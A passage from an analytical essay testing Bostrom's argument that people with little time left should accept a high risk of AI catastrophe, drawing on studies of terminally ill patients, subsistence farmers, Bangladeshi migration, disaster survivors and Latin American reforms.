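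This matters little for the timing, since people with 42 years left should launch at a risk of 18% and people with 36 at 20%. But it means that people in poor countries don't necessarily have little time left. A poor person probably does have fewer years left than a rich person of the same age, which is the comparison that matters for an individual's choice.

Access to treatment matters more. In Bostrom's models, everybody gets the longer life. He mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but does not analyze these differences. For someone with 40 years left and a one-in-ten chance of receiving a treatment that adds 20 years, the break-even risk is about 5%, compared with 33% if she were sure to get it.

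### What seriously ill and very old patients choose

Medical decisions give some evidence of what people near death actually want, though none of it concerns AI.

Someone who will probably die soon has little other use for her savings, so she may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) named this the dead-anyway effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death rises with the risk a person already faces, as Breyer and Felder (2005) describe in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*. In the simplest case, where money is worth nothing to people after death, someone with half another person's chance of survival pays twice as much for each percentage point.

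The dead-anyway effect doesn't show that illness makes people either more or less willing to gamble on AI. A sick person would pay more than a healthy person for each percentage point of survival, but an AI catastrophe harms her only if she would have survived her illness. If she has a 50% chance of surviving the illness, an additional 1% risk from AI reduces her overall chance of survival by half a percentage point. She would pay twice as much per point to avoid half the reduction, so she would pay the same total as a healthy person with the same savings and the life ahead that she would have if she recovered.

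The effect also depends on how people can use their money. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), an earlier version of Breyer and Felder's paper, points out that the usual explanation assumes there are no markets for annuities or life insurance. Pratt and Zeckhauser argued that society spends too much on concentrated risks, for instance on treatment instead of prevention. They did not think it should simply be guided by the high sums that endangered people would pay.

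High spending near the end of life is thus weak evidence of a taste for risk. In *Patients Value Metastatic Cancer Therapy More Highly Than Is Typically Shown*, Seabury, Goldman and colleagues (2012) used terminally ill patients' treatment choices to estimate what the therapy was worth to them. The average was 23 times its cost. Patients with little other use for their money could value therapy that highly even if they disliked gambling.

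A better test asks patients to choose between two sets of survival odds. Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012), in *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, compared "hopeful gambles" with "safe bets" with similar average survival. They surveyed 150 cancer patients in treatment, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2026). One option was a 50% chance of three more years and a 50% chance of no additional survival. The other was 18 months for certain. The survey found that 77% of patients preferred the gamble.

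Both options average 18 months, so a patient who valued every month equally would have no preference. Under Bostrom's curve, the gamble is worth about a sixth less than the sure 18 months. Most of these patients therefore wanted more risk than his model predicts, perhaps because 18 months was too short for what they still hoped to do.

The patients in the survey made a hypothetical choice, and Harris (2012), in *Survey*, reports the objection that such responses probably don't show what a patient would do in real life. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for the research, and companies that sell expensive cancer drugs benefit if insurers assign a monetary value to hope. The survey also didn't include healthy people facing the same choice, so it can't show that illness made the patients bolder.

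A later experiment points the same way. In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, 200 people with cancer or a history of it each answered ten questions about treatments that differed in cost, health and survival. They placed a positive value on a 5% or 10% chance of living ten years, compared with a fixed survival of two, three or five years. Patients differ a lot, however, so the average preference is a poor guide to any one patient's. *How Much Is Hope Worth?*, from the professional health economics society ISPOR, warns policymakers about "very diverse patterns of preferences" in this kind of research.

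People are much less willing to trade years of life for better health than for more years, at least in old age. Bostrom cites a 1998 study in which Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Their surrogate decision-makers systematically underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less.

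Bostrom uses the study to argue against the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little, but it also limits how far poor health can justify a gamble. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for good health values a year in her present condition at eleven-twelfths or more of a healthy year. She should accept at most an 8% risk of immediate death for a cure that restored her health without adding any time. Someone who saw a frail 85-year-old woman in a hospital bed might well guess a much higher figure. Any reason such patients have to run a large risk for superintelligence must therefore come from the extra years it might bring.

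### Family, posterity and the 1,400 years

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He also complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, Jan Kulveit similarly noted that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and wanted to work out what it implies on its own. He also states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

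Other readers thought the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was, and said he chose it to show that life expectancy can rise even at a high risk of catastrophe. He added that his fuller models do not always favour an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years. The arithmetic supports him, since with a 3% discount rate, going from 1,400 years to a billion raises the average person's break-even risk only from 44% to 45%. The discount rate matters much more than the lifespan, but he has no firmer basis for choosing it.

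Bostrom's answer about families is less convincing. An old woman might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, but he replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so such concerns roughly cancel out. Even if they cancel out on average, they shrink the differences between old and young, so a dying person who loves her family may have almost as much to lose as anyone else. Suppose a grandmother has 10 years left, her grandson has 70, and success would give each of them 20 more. If they think only of themselves, she breaks even at a 67% risk and he does at 22%. If they care about each other as much as themselves, both break even at 33%.

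Concern for people not yet born only favors delay, because none of them is waiting for a cure. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. With a 20% risk that research cuts by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case examined. Bostrom doubts that voters and governments care much about distant generations, and notes that countries spend far more on their present citizens. But when the potential gain is this large, even mild concern for posterity is enough to turn a short wait into a long one. The patient with two years left would almost certainly die before the launch if it were delayed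 by 11 years.

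## Living close to subsistence: caution and desperation

The curves used so far to value income are smooth, which implies that a small loss does only a little harm. This is often untrue for someone close to subsistence, because a small loss can mean losing a home or a farm. Such people may be unusually cautious or bold, depending on which side of the subsistence threshold they are.

### Safety first

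In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for investors who mainly want to avoid ruin. As Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) describe it in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, the investor sets a disaster level of wealth and considers only portfolios whose expected value is at least that high. From these, the investor chooses the one least likely to end below the disaster level.

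In *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, Roumasset (2023) describes a procedure that a farmer could follow. The farmer's disaster level is the income that covers the family's needs and urgent debts. A family that falls below it may have to sell its water buffalo, for instance, and may then be unable to prepare its land and lose the right to farm it. The farmer rules out every technique that is too likely to leave him below that level, then picks the most profitable of the rest. If none is safe enough, he picks the least risky.

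Suppose a family needs 10 sacks of grain and will accept a 5% risk of falling short. Its usual seed reliably yields 11 sacks. A new seed yields 20 sacks in nine years out of ten and 5 sacks in the other. The new seed yields far more on average, and a farmer who maximised expected utility would switch to it with gamma at 1, 2 or even 3. The safety-first family keeps the old seed because the new one carries a 10% risk of falling short.

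In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant*, the political scientist James Scott argued that peasants in Burma and Vietnam resisted innovation because they feared food shortages. He opened the book with R. H. Tawney's image of a man "standing permanently up to the neck in water", whom a ripple could drown (Galvin 2021, *Peasant Studies*). These peasants judged a landlord less by how much he took than by whether he left them enough to live on in a bad year, so they preferred paying a share of the harvest to paying a fixed rent.

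The link between poverty and caution can be overstated. Roumasset rejects the common view that fear of loss kept poor Filipino farmers from using enough fertiliser. He argues that a technique with more variable results isn't necessarily more likely to end in disaster. If a family needs 10 sacks, and the old method yields 9 or 11 while the new one yields 10 or 20, the new method is more variable, but only the old one can leave the family short.

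Uninsured everyday risks also make people near subsistence more cautious. A family that has 15 sacks and needs 10 can safely bet 4 on a coin toss, since losing still leaves it with 11. Now suppose the family also has an even chance of losing 2 sacks to pests or illness or gaining 2 through good luck. If it takes the bet, it has a one-in-four chance of losing both ways and ending up with 9, so the same bet is no longer safe.

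### Seasonal migration in Bangladesh

In *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014) studied seasonal migration for work, a gamble that hungry people were turning down even though it usually paid. In Rangpur, in north-western Bangladesh, work runs out and rice prices rise every autumn before the main harvest. Nearby cities have jobs pulling rickshaws or working on building sites, but most households don't send anyone.

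The researchers chose 1,900 households in 100 villages. Every household had little land and at least one member who had missed meals during the previous year's hungry season. In 68 randomly chosen villages, they offered each household about $8.50, roughly the cost of a return trip, if one member left to look for work. The money was a grant in 37 of these villages and an interest-free loan in the other 31. Households in 16 more villages received only information about jobs and wages, and those in the last 16 received nothing.

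Without the money, 36% of households sent a migrant, whether or not they had the information. The money raised that share to 58%, and the loan worked about as well as the grant. In households that sent someone because of the offer, family members at home spent 30–35% more and each ate 550–700 more calories a day. A year later, without a new offer, migration was still nine percentage points higher in the villages that had received the first one.

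A failed trip could be very costly for these families. The average return fare was 450 taka, enough to buy one person 1,000 calories a day for a month, which is close to the minimum for survival. The households nearest subsistence were the least likely to migrate without the offer and responded to it most strongly.

In 2011 the researchers tested the role of risk more directly with a loan that migrants did not have to repay if heavy rain in the city of Bogra ruined the market for casual work. This loan raised migration by 14 percentage points, about as much as an ordinary loan for migrants. A loan that people could take without travelling raised it by 10 points, but that estimate was statistically uncertain, so a shortage of cash probably wasn't the only obstacle.

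The size of the effect is harder to explain. In Bryan and colleagues' own model, households that can save should soon put aside enough to try a trip this profitable. The model can explain why so many stayed home for years only if people were more risk-averse than Bryan and colleagues consider plausible. *The Welfare Effects of Encouraging Rural–Urban Migration* (Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh, 2023) concludes from the same experiment that the subsidy helped mainly by giving vulnerable households better insurance. But some people may simply hate leaving, and an earlier version of the paper (Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh, 2018) also found a substantial dislike of migrating for reasons other than money.

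The results also held up poorly when the programme grew. In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) report that the loan offer raised migration by 25–40 percentage points in pilots but by only 12 at scale, and they attribute the drop to delegating the work to local organisations. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* counts two trials with strong benefits and two with no significant rise in migration. Evidence Action, the charity that ran the programme, has since closed it, and its *Exited Programs* says it is still unclear whether such subsidies are a cost-effective answer to seasonal poverty.

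So fear of falling below subsistence probably kept some of these families at home, though nobody knows how many. They had recently gone without meals, yet they seem to have thought they had more to lose than most observers would have said.

### The desperation threshold

Poor people also take some very bad gambles. American state lotteries pay back about 70 cents of every dollar. In states with lotteries, the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends $600 a year on tickets, four times as much as in the richest 1%. Du Buisson de Courson (2026) gives these figures in *The desperation threshold*, his doctoral thesis.

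*Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) proposes a single explanation for both the caution and the gambling, based on the fact that many basic needs are hard to divide. A tenant who pays 90% of her rent, for example, can still be evicted. An extra dollar is therefore worth a great deal to someone it lifts to the threshold for meeting her needs, but little to someone who would still fall short or is already well above it. The resulting utility curve is S-shaped, with a cliff at the threshold and a flat "rock bottom" below it.

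Suppose four women each need at least 10 units of resources and, for now, care only about meeting that need. Each can keep what she has or toss a coin to win or lose 4 units.

| Has now | After losing or winning | Chance of having 10 if she keeps what she has | Chance of having 10 if she gambles | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 or 24 | 100% | 100% | Indifferent |
| 12 | 8 or 16 | 100% | 50% | Refuses |
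| 8 | 4 or 12 | 0% | 50% | Accepts |
| 5 | 1 or 9 | 0% | 0% | Indifferent |

The woman with 12 refuses the same gamble that the woman with 8 accepts, although both want the same thing. Roumasset's safety-first farmer would choose as they do, because each picks the option that is less likely to leave her short. Roy's rule doesn't cover the woman with 8, since neither of her options has an expected value of 10. The poorest woman has no reason to take this gamble, because she would need a bigger prize to get over the threshold.

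Real needs are less all-or-nothing than this. In a test of the model, de Courson and his colleagues used a smoother curve. If x is a person's resources minus the threshold, the value of those resources is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) + x ÷ 50

where the second term applies only above the threshold. On this curve, the woman with 12 accepts the gamble only if her chance of winning is at least 80%, while the woman with 8 accepts a 13% chance, at which she can expect to lose about 3 units on average. The poorest woman now gambles too, because ending up with 9 is better than having 5.

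All four women share this curve, so again only their stakes differ. Prospect theory, by contrast, is a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have.

Biologists reached the same idea by studying starvation, and call it the energy-budget rule. A small bird in winter must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. If a steady source of food will provide enough, the bird should stick to it. If not, the bird should try a patchy source that might provide a lot or nothing, because it will otherwise starve overnight.

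### How well the model predicts behaviour

In the laboratory, people follow the rule closely. A typical experiment pays participants only if they collect a minimum number of points, and they switch to the riskier option when the safe one can no longer get them to that minimum. One experiment also varied whether the choices were described as gains or losses, but the description mattered considerably less than whether people had enough. However, the experimenters told participants exactly what the minimum was, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

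Some real-life evidence comes from a 1974 study by Kunreuther and Wright, which du Buisson de Courson describes. It looked at farmers in Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South who could grow food or a cash crop such as jute or cotton. The cash crop often bought more food on average, but how much it bought varied much more from year to year. Farmers with medium-sized farms planted less of their land with the cash crop than those with large farms, as caution would predict, but the share rose again on the smallest farms.

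In the most direct test in rich countries, Du Buisson de Courson and his colleagues in Daniel Nettle's research group used a monthly survey that followed 472 adults in Britain and France for a year from September 2022. Each month, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum ranging from €100 to €700. Someone who cared only about average winnings would gamble whenever the sure sum was below €400. On average, participants gambled 2.3 times out of seven.

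The researchers measured hardship by comparing income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy, and by how likely people thought they were to become destitute or lose their home or job. The table shows how common extreme answers were.

| Group | Refused every gamble | Accepted more than four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
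| Lowest 5% by own sense of security | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Complete refusal and heavy gambling were both more common among people in hardship, although the rise from 6.0% to 8.4% could be due to chance. Even among those who felt least secure, complete refusal was twice as common as heavy gambling. Average risk taking was also lower in both groups than in the whole sample.

The researchers expected risk taking to fall as resources fell, then rise again at the very bottom. They found this V-shape when they measured resources by people's sense of security and fitted two straight lines, but only 3.9% of answers fell below the turning point. The pattern was not significant when they fitted a smooth curve, and the income measure showed no reliable rise at the bottom. The two measures may differ because people know better than a researcher how close they are to being unable to meet their basic needs.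 It is also possible that panic with some other cause makes people both feel less secure and gamble more.

Participants in this survey could not lose anything they already had. At worst, they would get nothing instead of the sure sum, so a desperate person should have found the gamble fairly easy to accept.

Desperate risk taking also looks rare when researchers ask people about their lives. In *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or antisocial behaviour, such as stealing, appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. Many others got through bad periods with help from family or the state, so their own income was a poor guide to how desperate they were.

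A common objection is that the model can explain almost any behavior. Researchers seldom know where a person's threshold is, so they can attribute caution to being above it and boldness to being below it. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some patterns would count against the model, such as people with middling resources taking the most risk. That is fair, but the model still explains why poor people differ from one another better than it predicts what a particular poor person will do.

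### When the bad outcome is extinction

In the model, a fall from 8 units to 4 counts as almost no loss, because the woman can't meet her needs at either level. But she is alive at 4, and she may have children and a chance of better years. Her curve doesn't include death. The bird dies if it misses the threshold, so it really does have nothing to lose.

To apply the model to an AI catastrophe, one has to add the value of being alive. Let L be how much better it is to be alive and destitute than to be dead, on a scale where meeting one's basic needs is worth about 1. Suppose that successful AI would add 4 units to anyone's resources and that failure would kill everyone. The break-even risks are then:

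| L | Woman with 8 units | Woman with 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 18% |
| 1 | 42% | 9% |
| 5 | 14% | 3% |

The woman below the threshold accepts more risk in every row, so the model supports the claim that hardship can justify a larger gamble. The size of that gamble depends mostly on L, which neither the survey gambles nor the migration experiment measures. An L of zero fits someone who will die soon unless the gamble succeeds, like Bostrom's heart patient, but not someone who is behind on the rent.

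Desperation is also often temporary. If L is 1 and the woman with 8 has an even chance of getting back to 12 by next season without AI, her break-even risk drops from 42% to 21%.

The woman with 12 units has reason to worry about AI even if it cannot kill anyone. Suppose it would raise pay by 4 units for three-quarters of the workers in her trade and lower it by 4 units for the rest. The average worker would gain 2 units, but she should oppose the change because she needs an 80% chance of winning to accept that gamble and has only a 75% chance.

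Scott traced the peasant uprisings of 1930 and 1931 in Vietnam and Burma partly to colonial taxes that stayed the same in good years and bad, and so could push a family below subsistence in a poor year. *Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009) summarises his claim that rebellion depends on people's values and expectations as well as on how deprived they are. Millions of households just above subsistence could therefore resist rapid AI development, even if they are poor and would gain from it on average.

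Insurance could make people near subsistence more willing to risk losing their jobs to AI. The Bangladeshi villagers were more willing to travel when someone else bore part of the cost of failure, and a government could similarly promise that nobody who loses a job to AI will fall below the subsistence threshold. It could not insure people against extinction, because there would be no survivors to pay or receive compensation.

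## Recent losses, disasters and national crises

In prospect theory, people judge gains and losses against a reference point that depends on what they are used to having. Unlike a subsistence threshold, this point moves when their fortunes change. Someone who has just fallen below it may gamble to get back even if she is still rich, while a poor person whose life is improving may feel no such urge.

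### Reference points

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based the theory on simple choices between hypothetical sums. In one pair of questions, 80% of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The average gain or loss from each gamble was 3,200, so both majorities chose the option that was worse on average.

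Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with a curve showing how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and each extra unit of gain or loss matters less the further a person already is from that point. Someone already down 2 units therefore minds losing another 2 less than she minded losing the first 2.

People can be slow to accept a loss and may keep comparing everything with what they used to have, so their reference point need not be what they have now. Kahneman and Tversky thought that a person who "has not made peace with his losses" would probably accept gambles he would otherwise refuse.

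On a simple curve of this kind, a gain of x units has a value of √x and a loss of x units has a value of −2√x. Suppose four women can each keep what they have or take a gamble that wins or loses 2 units.

| | Used to have | Has now | Lowest chance of winning she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, after a loss | 20 | 18 | 29% |
| Rich, no change | 18 | 18 | 67% |
| Poor, no change | 6 | 6 | 67% |
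| Poor, after a gain | 4 | 6 | 71% |

The first woman still feels the loss of 2 units, which she values at −2.8. Winning would bring her back to zero and losing would take her to −4, so she would accept a 30% chance of winning. The last woman is a third as wealthy, but she has something to protect and wants much better odds. Wealth plays no part in the calculation, so a poor woman who had fallen from 8 units to 6 would gamble exactly as the first woman does.

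In the full theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, which makes long shots such as lottery tickets more attractive. The table does not include this effect.

### Homeowners after the Brisbane flood

Researchers can't ethically impose large financial losses on people to study how they respond, but they can study people who have suffered such losses in a disaster. In January 2011, a flood in the Australian city of Brisbane reached some houses and stopped just short of others nearby. In *Variation in Risk Seeking Behavior in a Natural Experiment on Large Losses*, Page, Savage and Torgler (2012) compared the two groups of homeowners eight to nine weeks later. Their assistants surveyed 220 homeowners on their doorsteps and let them choose between 10 Australian dollars and a $10 scratch card with a top prize of $500,000 as a reward.

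Owners whose homes had flooded were about 50% more likely to take the card. The likelihood changed most between houses where the water stopped 75 centimetres below the living area and houses where it rose 75 centimetres above it. Owners' reported loss in house value rose by about $70,000 over the same range. The two groups didn't differ significantly in income, age, insurance or official flood risk before the event.

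This is good evidence that the flood changed people's choices, though probably not because they were poorer. House values varied so much on both sides of the waterline that, even after the flood, the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Despite their large losses, many flooded owners were still better off than neighbours who had lost nothing.

The link to the size of the loss is weaker. Owners' estimates of how much value their houses had lost didn't significantly predict whether they took the scratch card. The relationship became significant only when the researchers used the height of the water to estimate losses. They defend this choice by arguing that owners' estimates are imprecise. People who take a scratch card also don't know its odds, so the flood may have made people more comfortable with unknown odds rather than with risk itself. And anyone who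 chose the card was giving up only $10.

### Villagers in East Java

A much larger study, *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters* (Cameron and Shah, 2013), found the opposite. The researchers offered about 1,550 people in 120 Indonesian villages a choice of six gambles for real money. The safest guaranteed 10,000 rupiah, roughly a day's wage, and the two riskiest paid twice that on average.

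About a tenth of the villages had suffered a flood or an earthquake in the previous three years. People in the affected villages were seven percentage points, or 41%, less likely to choose either of the two riskiest gambles.

Cameron and Shah think that a disaster makes people expect another one. People who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake overestimated the odds of a repeat within a year and expected it to be severe. They were then more cautious about other gambles, because another disaster might strike at the same time. In an earlier version of the paper, Cameron and Shah (2012) report that these inflated fears lasted about five years. Lost income also explained some of the caution, and informal insurance partly offset it.

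Flooded owners in Brisbane also thought another flood was more likely than their neighbours did, but this belief didn't predict who took the scratch card. They may have had less to fear in the short run because the wet season was ending.

Migration seems unlikely to explain much of the Indonesian result. Page and colleagues object that bold people may have moved away from the damaged villages, leaving cautious people behind. But only about 5% of the sample left their villages in the two years after the experiment, and people from villages hit by a disaster were no more likely to leave than others.

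### Other disasters and violence

Research on other shocks doesn't settle the matter. In *Risk loving after the storm*, Eckel, El-Gamal and Wilson (2009) found that people evacuated to Houston after Hurricane Katrina had an unusually strong taste for risk soon after the storm. They compared these evacuees with a second sample of evacuees a year later and with similar Houston residents. They attribute the boldness to trauma and stress, not to a reference point. Page and colleagues add that the two samples of evacuees may have contained different kinds of people to begin with.

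Researchers can avoid that problem by following the same people over time. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) did so using national surveys from before and after Japan's 2011 earthquake. In one question, people said what they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen. Men in places where the earthquake was more intense became more willing to take risks, and the effect was almost as large five years later. Women showed no such change. Prospect theory does not obviously explain why only men changed, and it is hard to explain an effect that lasts five years by saying that people have not yet got used to a loss.

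Indonesian survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami fit the theory better. *Evolution of Risk Aversion Over Five Years After a Major Natural Disaster* (Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas, 2023) found that people directly exposed to the disaster at first chose riskier hypothetical incomes than others did, but the difference had disappeared a year later. However, a study in Thailand, which Cameron and Shah cite, found that the tsunami made people more cautious.

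Violence also has mixed effects. Post-election violence in Kenya interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people. Jakiela and Ozier's *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* compares answers to hypothetical lottery questions from before and after the violence, which made respondents sharply more averse to risk. But in Burundi, another team linked exposure to civil war with greater risk tolerance.

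A study in Afghanistan suggests that what people have in mind when asked about risk may affect their answers. In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) matched the hypothetical choices of 1,127 civilians with military records of attacks near them. Exposure to attacks was only weakly related to people's choices. But among people exposed to violence, those randomly chosen to recall something frightening showed a stronger preference for certainty. This finding is disputed. In a comment on the study, Vieider (2018) reported new experiments and concluded that the apparent preference for certainty may come from people answering partly at random.

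Differences in timing don't explain the conflict. The results in the table don't fit a pattern in which people become bold just after a loss and cautious once they have had time to think about the next one.

| Shock | When people made the choices | Risk taking |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | Shortly after | Higher |
| Kenya's post-election violence | Immediately after | Lower |
| Brisbane flood | 8–9 weeks after | Higher |
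| Tsunami, Indonesia | Repeatedly over five years | Higher at first, no difference from a year on |
| Earthquake, Japan | One and five years after | Higher among men |
| Floods and earthquakes, East Java | Up to three years after | Lower |

The studies from the United States, Australia and Japan all found more risk taking, at least in some people, while some studies from poorer countries found more and others found less. Perhaps a shock makes people bolder when they have savings, insurance or a state to fall back on, and more careful when the next shock could ruin them. The Indonesian tsunami survivors and the Burundians don't fit that pattern, and with so few studies the pattern could easily be chance. The evidence doesn't show that a disaster makes poor people reckless.

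### Hyperinflation and drastic reform in Latin America

Around 1990, new presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Peru imposed harsh programmes of spending cuts, higher public-sector prices and free-market reform. Scholars had expected voters in such fragile democracies to rebel. According to Weyland (2000), in *Os riscos na reestruturação econômica da América Latina*, most voters supported the programmes, at least at first. Weyland uses prospect theory to explain this support, arguing that runaway inflation had put voters in a position of loss.

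Argentina is Weyland's clearest case. Miller's *Constitutional Moments, Precommitment, and Fundamental Reform* describes how, when Argentines voted on 14 May 1989, the country had defaulted on its foreign debt and output was falling, while neighbouring Chile prospered. Prices rose by 114.5% in June alone, and by 1,470% over the year to that point. People had no time to get used to being poorer, which Weyland thinks is why they still measured their situation against the past.

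The winner, Carlos Menem, came from a poor, remote province and had beaten his own party's leadership to become its candidate. He had campaigned as a populist, but in office he abandoned his party's long commitment to a large state role in the economy, sold most public companies, suspended payments on the government's domestic debt and, in 1991, fixed the currency to the dollar by law. The unions that supported his party had defeated the previous government's economic plans and could have turned against him.

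Argentines had not voted for Menem's 1989 plan, but 72–77% of residents of Greater Buenos Aires rated it positively in the months after he announced it, before it had produced much benefit. Menem slowed the reforms from 1992, when the economy was recovering, and imposed new austerity in 1995 after a financial crisis in Mexico spread to Argentina. Weyland takes this timing as a sign that circumstances, rather than personality, made Menem bold.

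Peruvians elected Alberto Fujimori, whom hardly anyone had heard of. When a senator asked a market trader why she was voting for him, she said it was because he hadn't done anything yet.

Venezuela is the most useful comparison. Its economy had stagnated for a decade and poverty was widespread, but prices rose by only 29.5% in 1988. In a survey that year, 39% said they had recently become worse off, 24% said they were better off and the rest saw no change. President Carlos Andrés Pérez foresaw a fiscal and foreign-payments crisis and imposed a shock programme in February 1989. Only about a quarter of Venezuelans supported it, and at least 300 people died in the unrest that followed. Pérez remained unpopular even when the economy grew by 10.4% in 1991.

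In Chile, where growth was strong and inflation low, the democratic opposition had spent years attacking the free-market system that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had built, but it kept most of that system after winning power. President Patricio Aylwin's approval stayed at 65–75%. Weyland interprets this as caution among people who expected gains and didn't want to endanger them.

### Whether a safe option was left

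A rival explanation is that the crisis left these countries no better option than drastic reform. If the old economic model was collapsing, even a very cautious voter might have supported drastic reform. Some economists argued that it was also safer than slow reform, which gives its opponents time to organise.

Weyland replies that slower reform was possible and would probably have cost less. He points out that events tend to look inevitable in hindsight, and that politicians who have imposed painful measures like to say they had no choice. Fujimori took the harshest option his advisers were considering. Menem adopted a less flexible link to the dollar than some of his advisers had proposed, but he didn't always take the boldest option, since his first economic team rejected a plan even more drastic than its own.

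These replies show that the presidents had some choice, but not what the public believed about the alternatives, and an explanation based on prospect theory depends on those beliefs. Suppose that gradual reform was sure to leave a family with 5 units of income, while drastic reform offered an even chance of 8 or 4. The gamble averages 6, so a family that had never lost anything could accept it too. Accepting the gamble would clearly point to a taste for risk only if it averaged less than the sure income, and nobody measured what odds Argentines gave Menem's plan.

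Venezuela doesn't help distinguish between the explanations either. Just over half of Venezuelans thought the austerity measures were unnecessary, which suggests they believed a safer option existed. If so, they would have rejected the programme under either theory. The five countries are fairly good evidence that a sudden and visible crisis makes people accept drastic measures. They are weaker evidence on whether people accept them because they feel a loss or because they think the alternatives are worse.

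### National decline and AI

If prospect theory applies to nations, a rich country in sudden decline may gamble more on AI than a poorer one that is growing. The rich woman who had just lost 2 units accepted a 29% chance of winning, while the poor woman who had just gained 2 required 71%. This differs from the polling company Ipsos's distinction between countries that defend the status quo and countries that want to change it, because a country can want change without having lost anything.

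The poorer country may still have more to gain from AI, as it does whenever success would bring everyone to the same level. This larger potential gain works against the effect of recent loss, and prospect theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Slow decline may not be enough to make people willing to gamble. Venezuelans still rejected a gamble after a bad decade, perhaps because they had time to lower their expectations. Leaders can also influence the reference point. Menem, Fujimori and Brazil's president Fernando Collor reminded voters of their countries' past greatness or progress, which made the present look more like a loss. A politician who wants to speed up AI development could do the same in a country where living standards have barely changed, for instance by describing a rival's lead in AI as the loss of a position that belonged to their own country.

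A recent loss can greatly raise an individual's break-even risk. Suppose two women each have 6 units, but one of them had 8 until recently. Successful AI would bring both to 8, and failure would kill them, which is treated for now only as a fall to zero units. On the curve used above, the woman with the recent loss should accept a risk of up to 50%, and the other woman up to 22%. If success brought them to 20 units, these limits would be 69% and 43%.

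Death is surely worse than having no income, though. If it is ten times as bad on this scale, the first pair of figures falls to 5% and 3%. The recent loss still makes a difference, but both women should refuse the gamble at most of the risk levels named by AI researchers who are worried. The field studies can't show which version is closer to the truth, because nobody in them chose between a recovery and death.

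Countries can try again after an economic reform fails, but they could not after an AI catastrophe, which limits the comparison between the two gambles. Collor's plan had the support of 71–81% of Brazilians in its first weeks, but by early 1991 only 20% thought his government was good. Politicians later impeached both him and Pérez. Argentina abandoned its fixed exchange rate in January 2002, after a deep recession and a default. These policies ended too late for many people who had lost jobs or savings, but the countries survived and could try others.

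Boldness after a loss may be brief. A year after the tsunami, the survivors in Indonesia were no more willing to take risks than other people. A country that rushed to build superintelligence in the months after an economic collapse could take an irreversible risk that most of its people would refuse a year later.

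## Measured attitudes to risk in poor and rich countries

The reasons to gamble on AI discussed so far come from a person's situation, such as how long she expects to live, how close she is to ruin or what she has just lost. People in poor countries might also have a different attitude to risk itself, and choose differently even when the stakes and the odds are the same. Economists who have tested this found, puzzlingly, that people in poorer countries seem more willing to take risks on average, even though richer people are more willing within a country.

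### Paid lotteries and survey questions

Vieider, Beyene and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring risk preferences in rural Ethiopia*, ran a typical lottery test with 504 household heads in 36 villages. Many villagers could not read, so interviewers laid out banknotes and coloured ping-pong balls on a table. In one task, a villager chose between a 50% chance of winning 40 birr and a sure sum, which rose from 0 to 40 birr in steps of 1. The sum at which the villager switched from the lottery to the sure money is called the certainty equivalent.

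The lottery's expected value is half of 40, or 20 birr. Someone who switches at 20 birr is risk-neutral, someone who switches at 15 is risk-averse, and someone who holds out for 25 is risk-seeking. The median villager switched at 22.5 birr. Interviewers repeated the task with six other probabilities, then played out one randomly chosen decision for real money to give villagers a reason to answer honestly.

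| Chance of winning 40 birr | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 12 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 22.5 |
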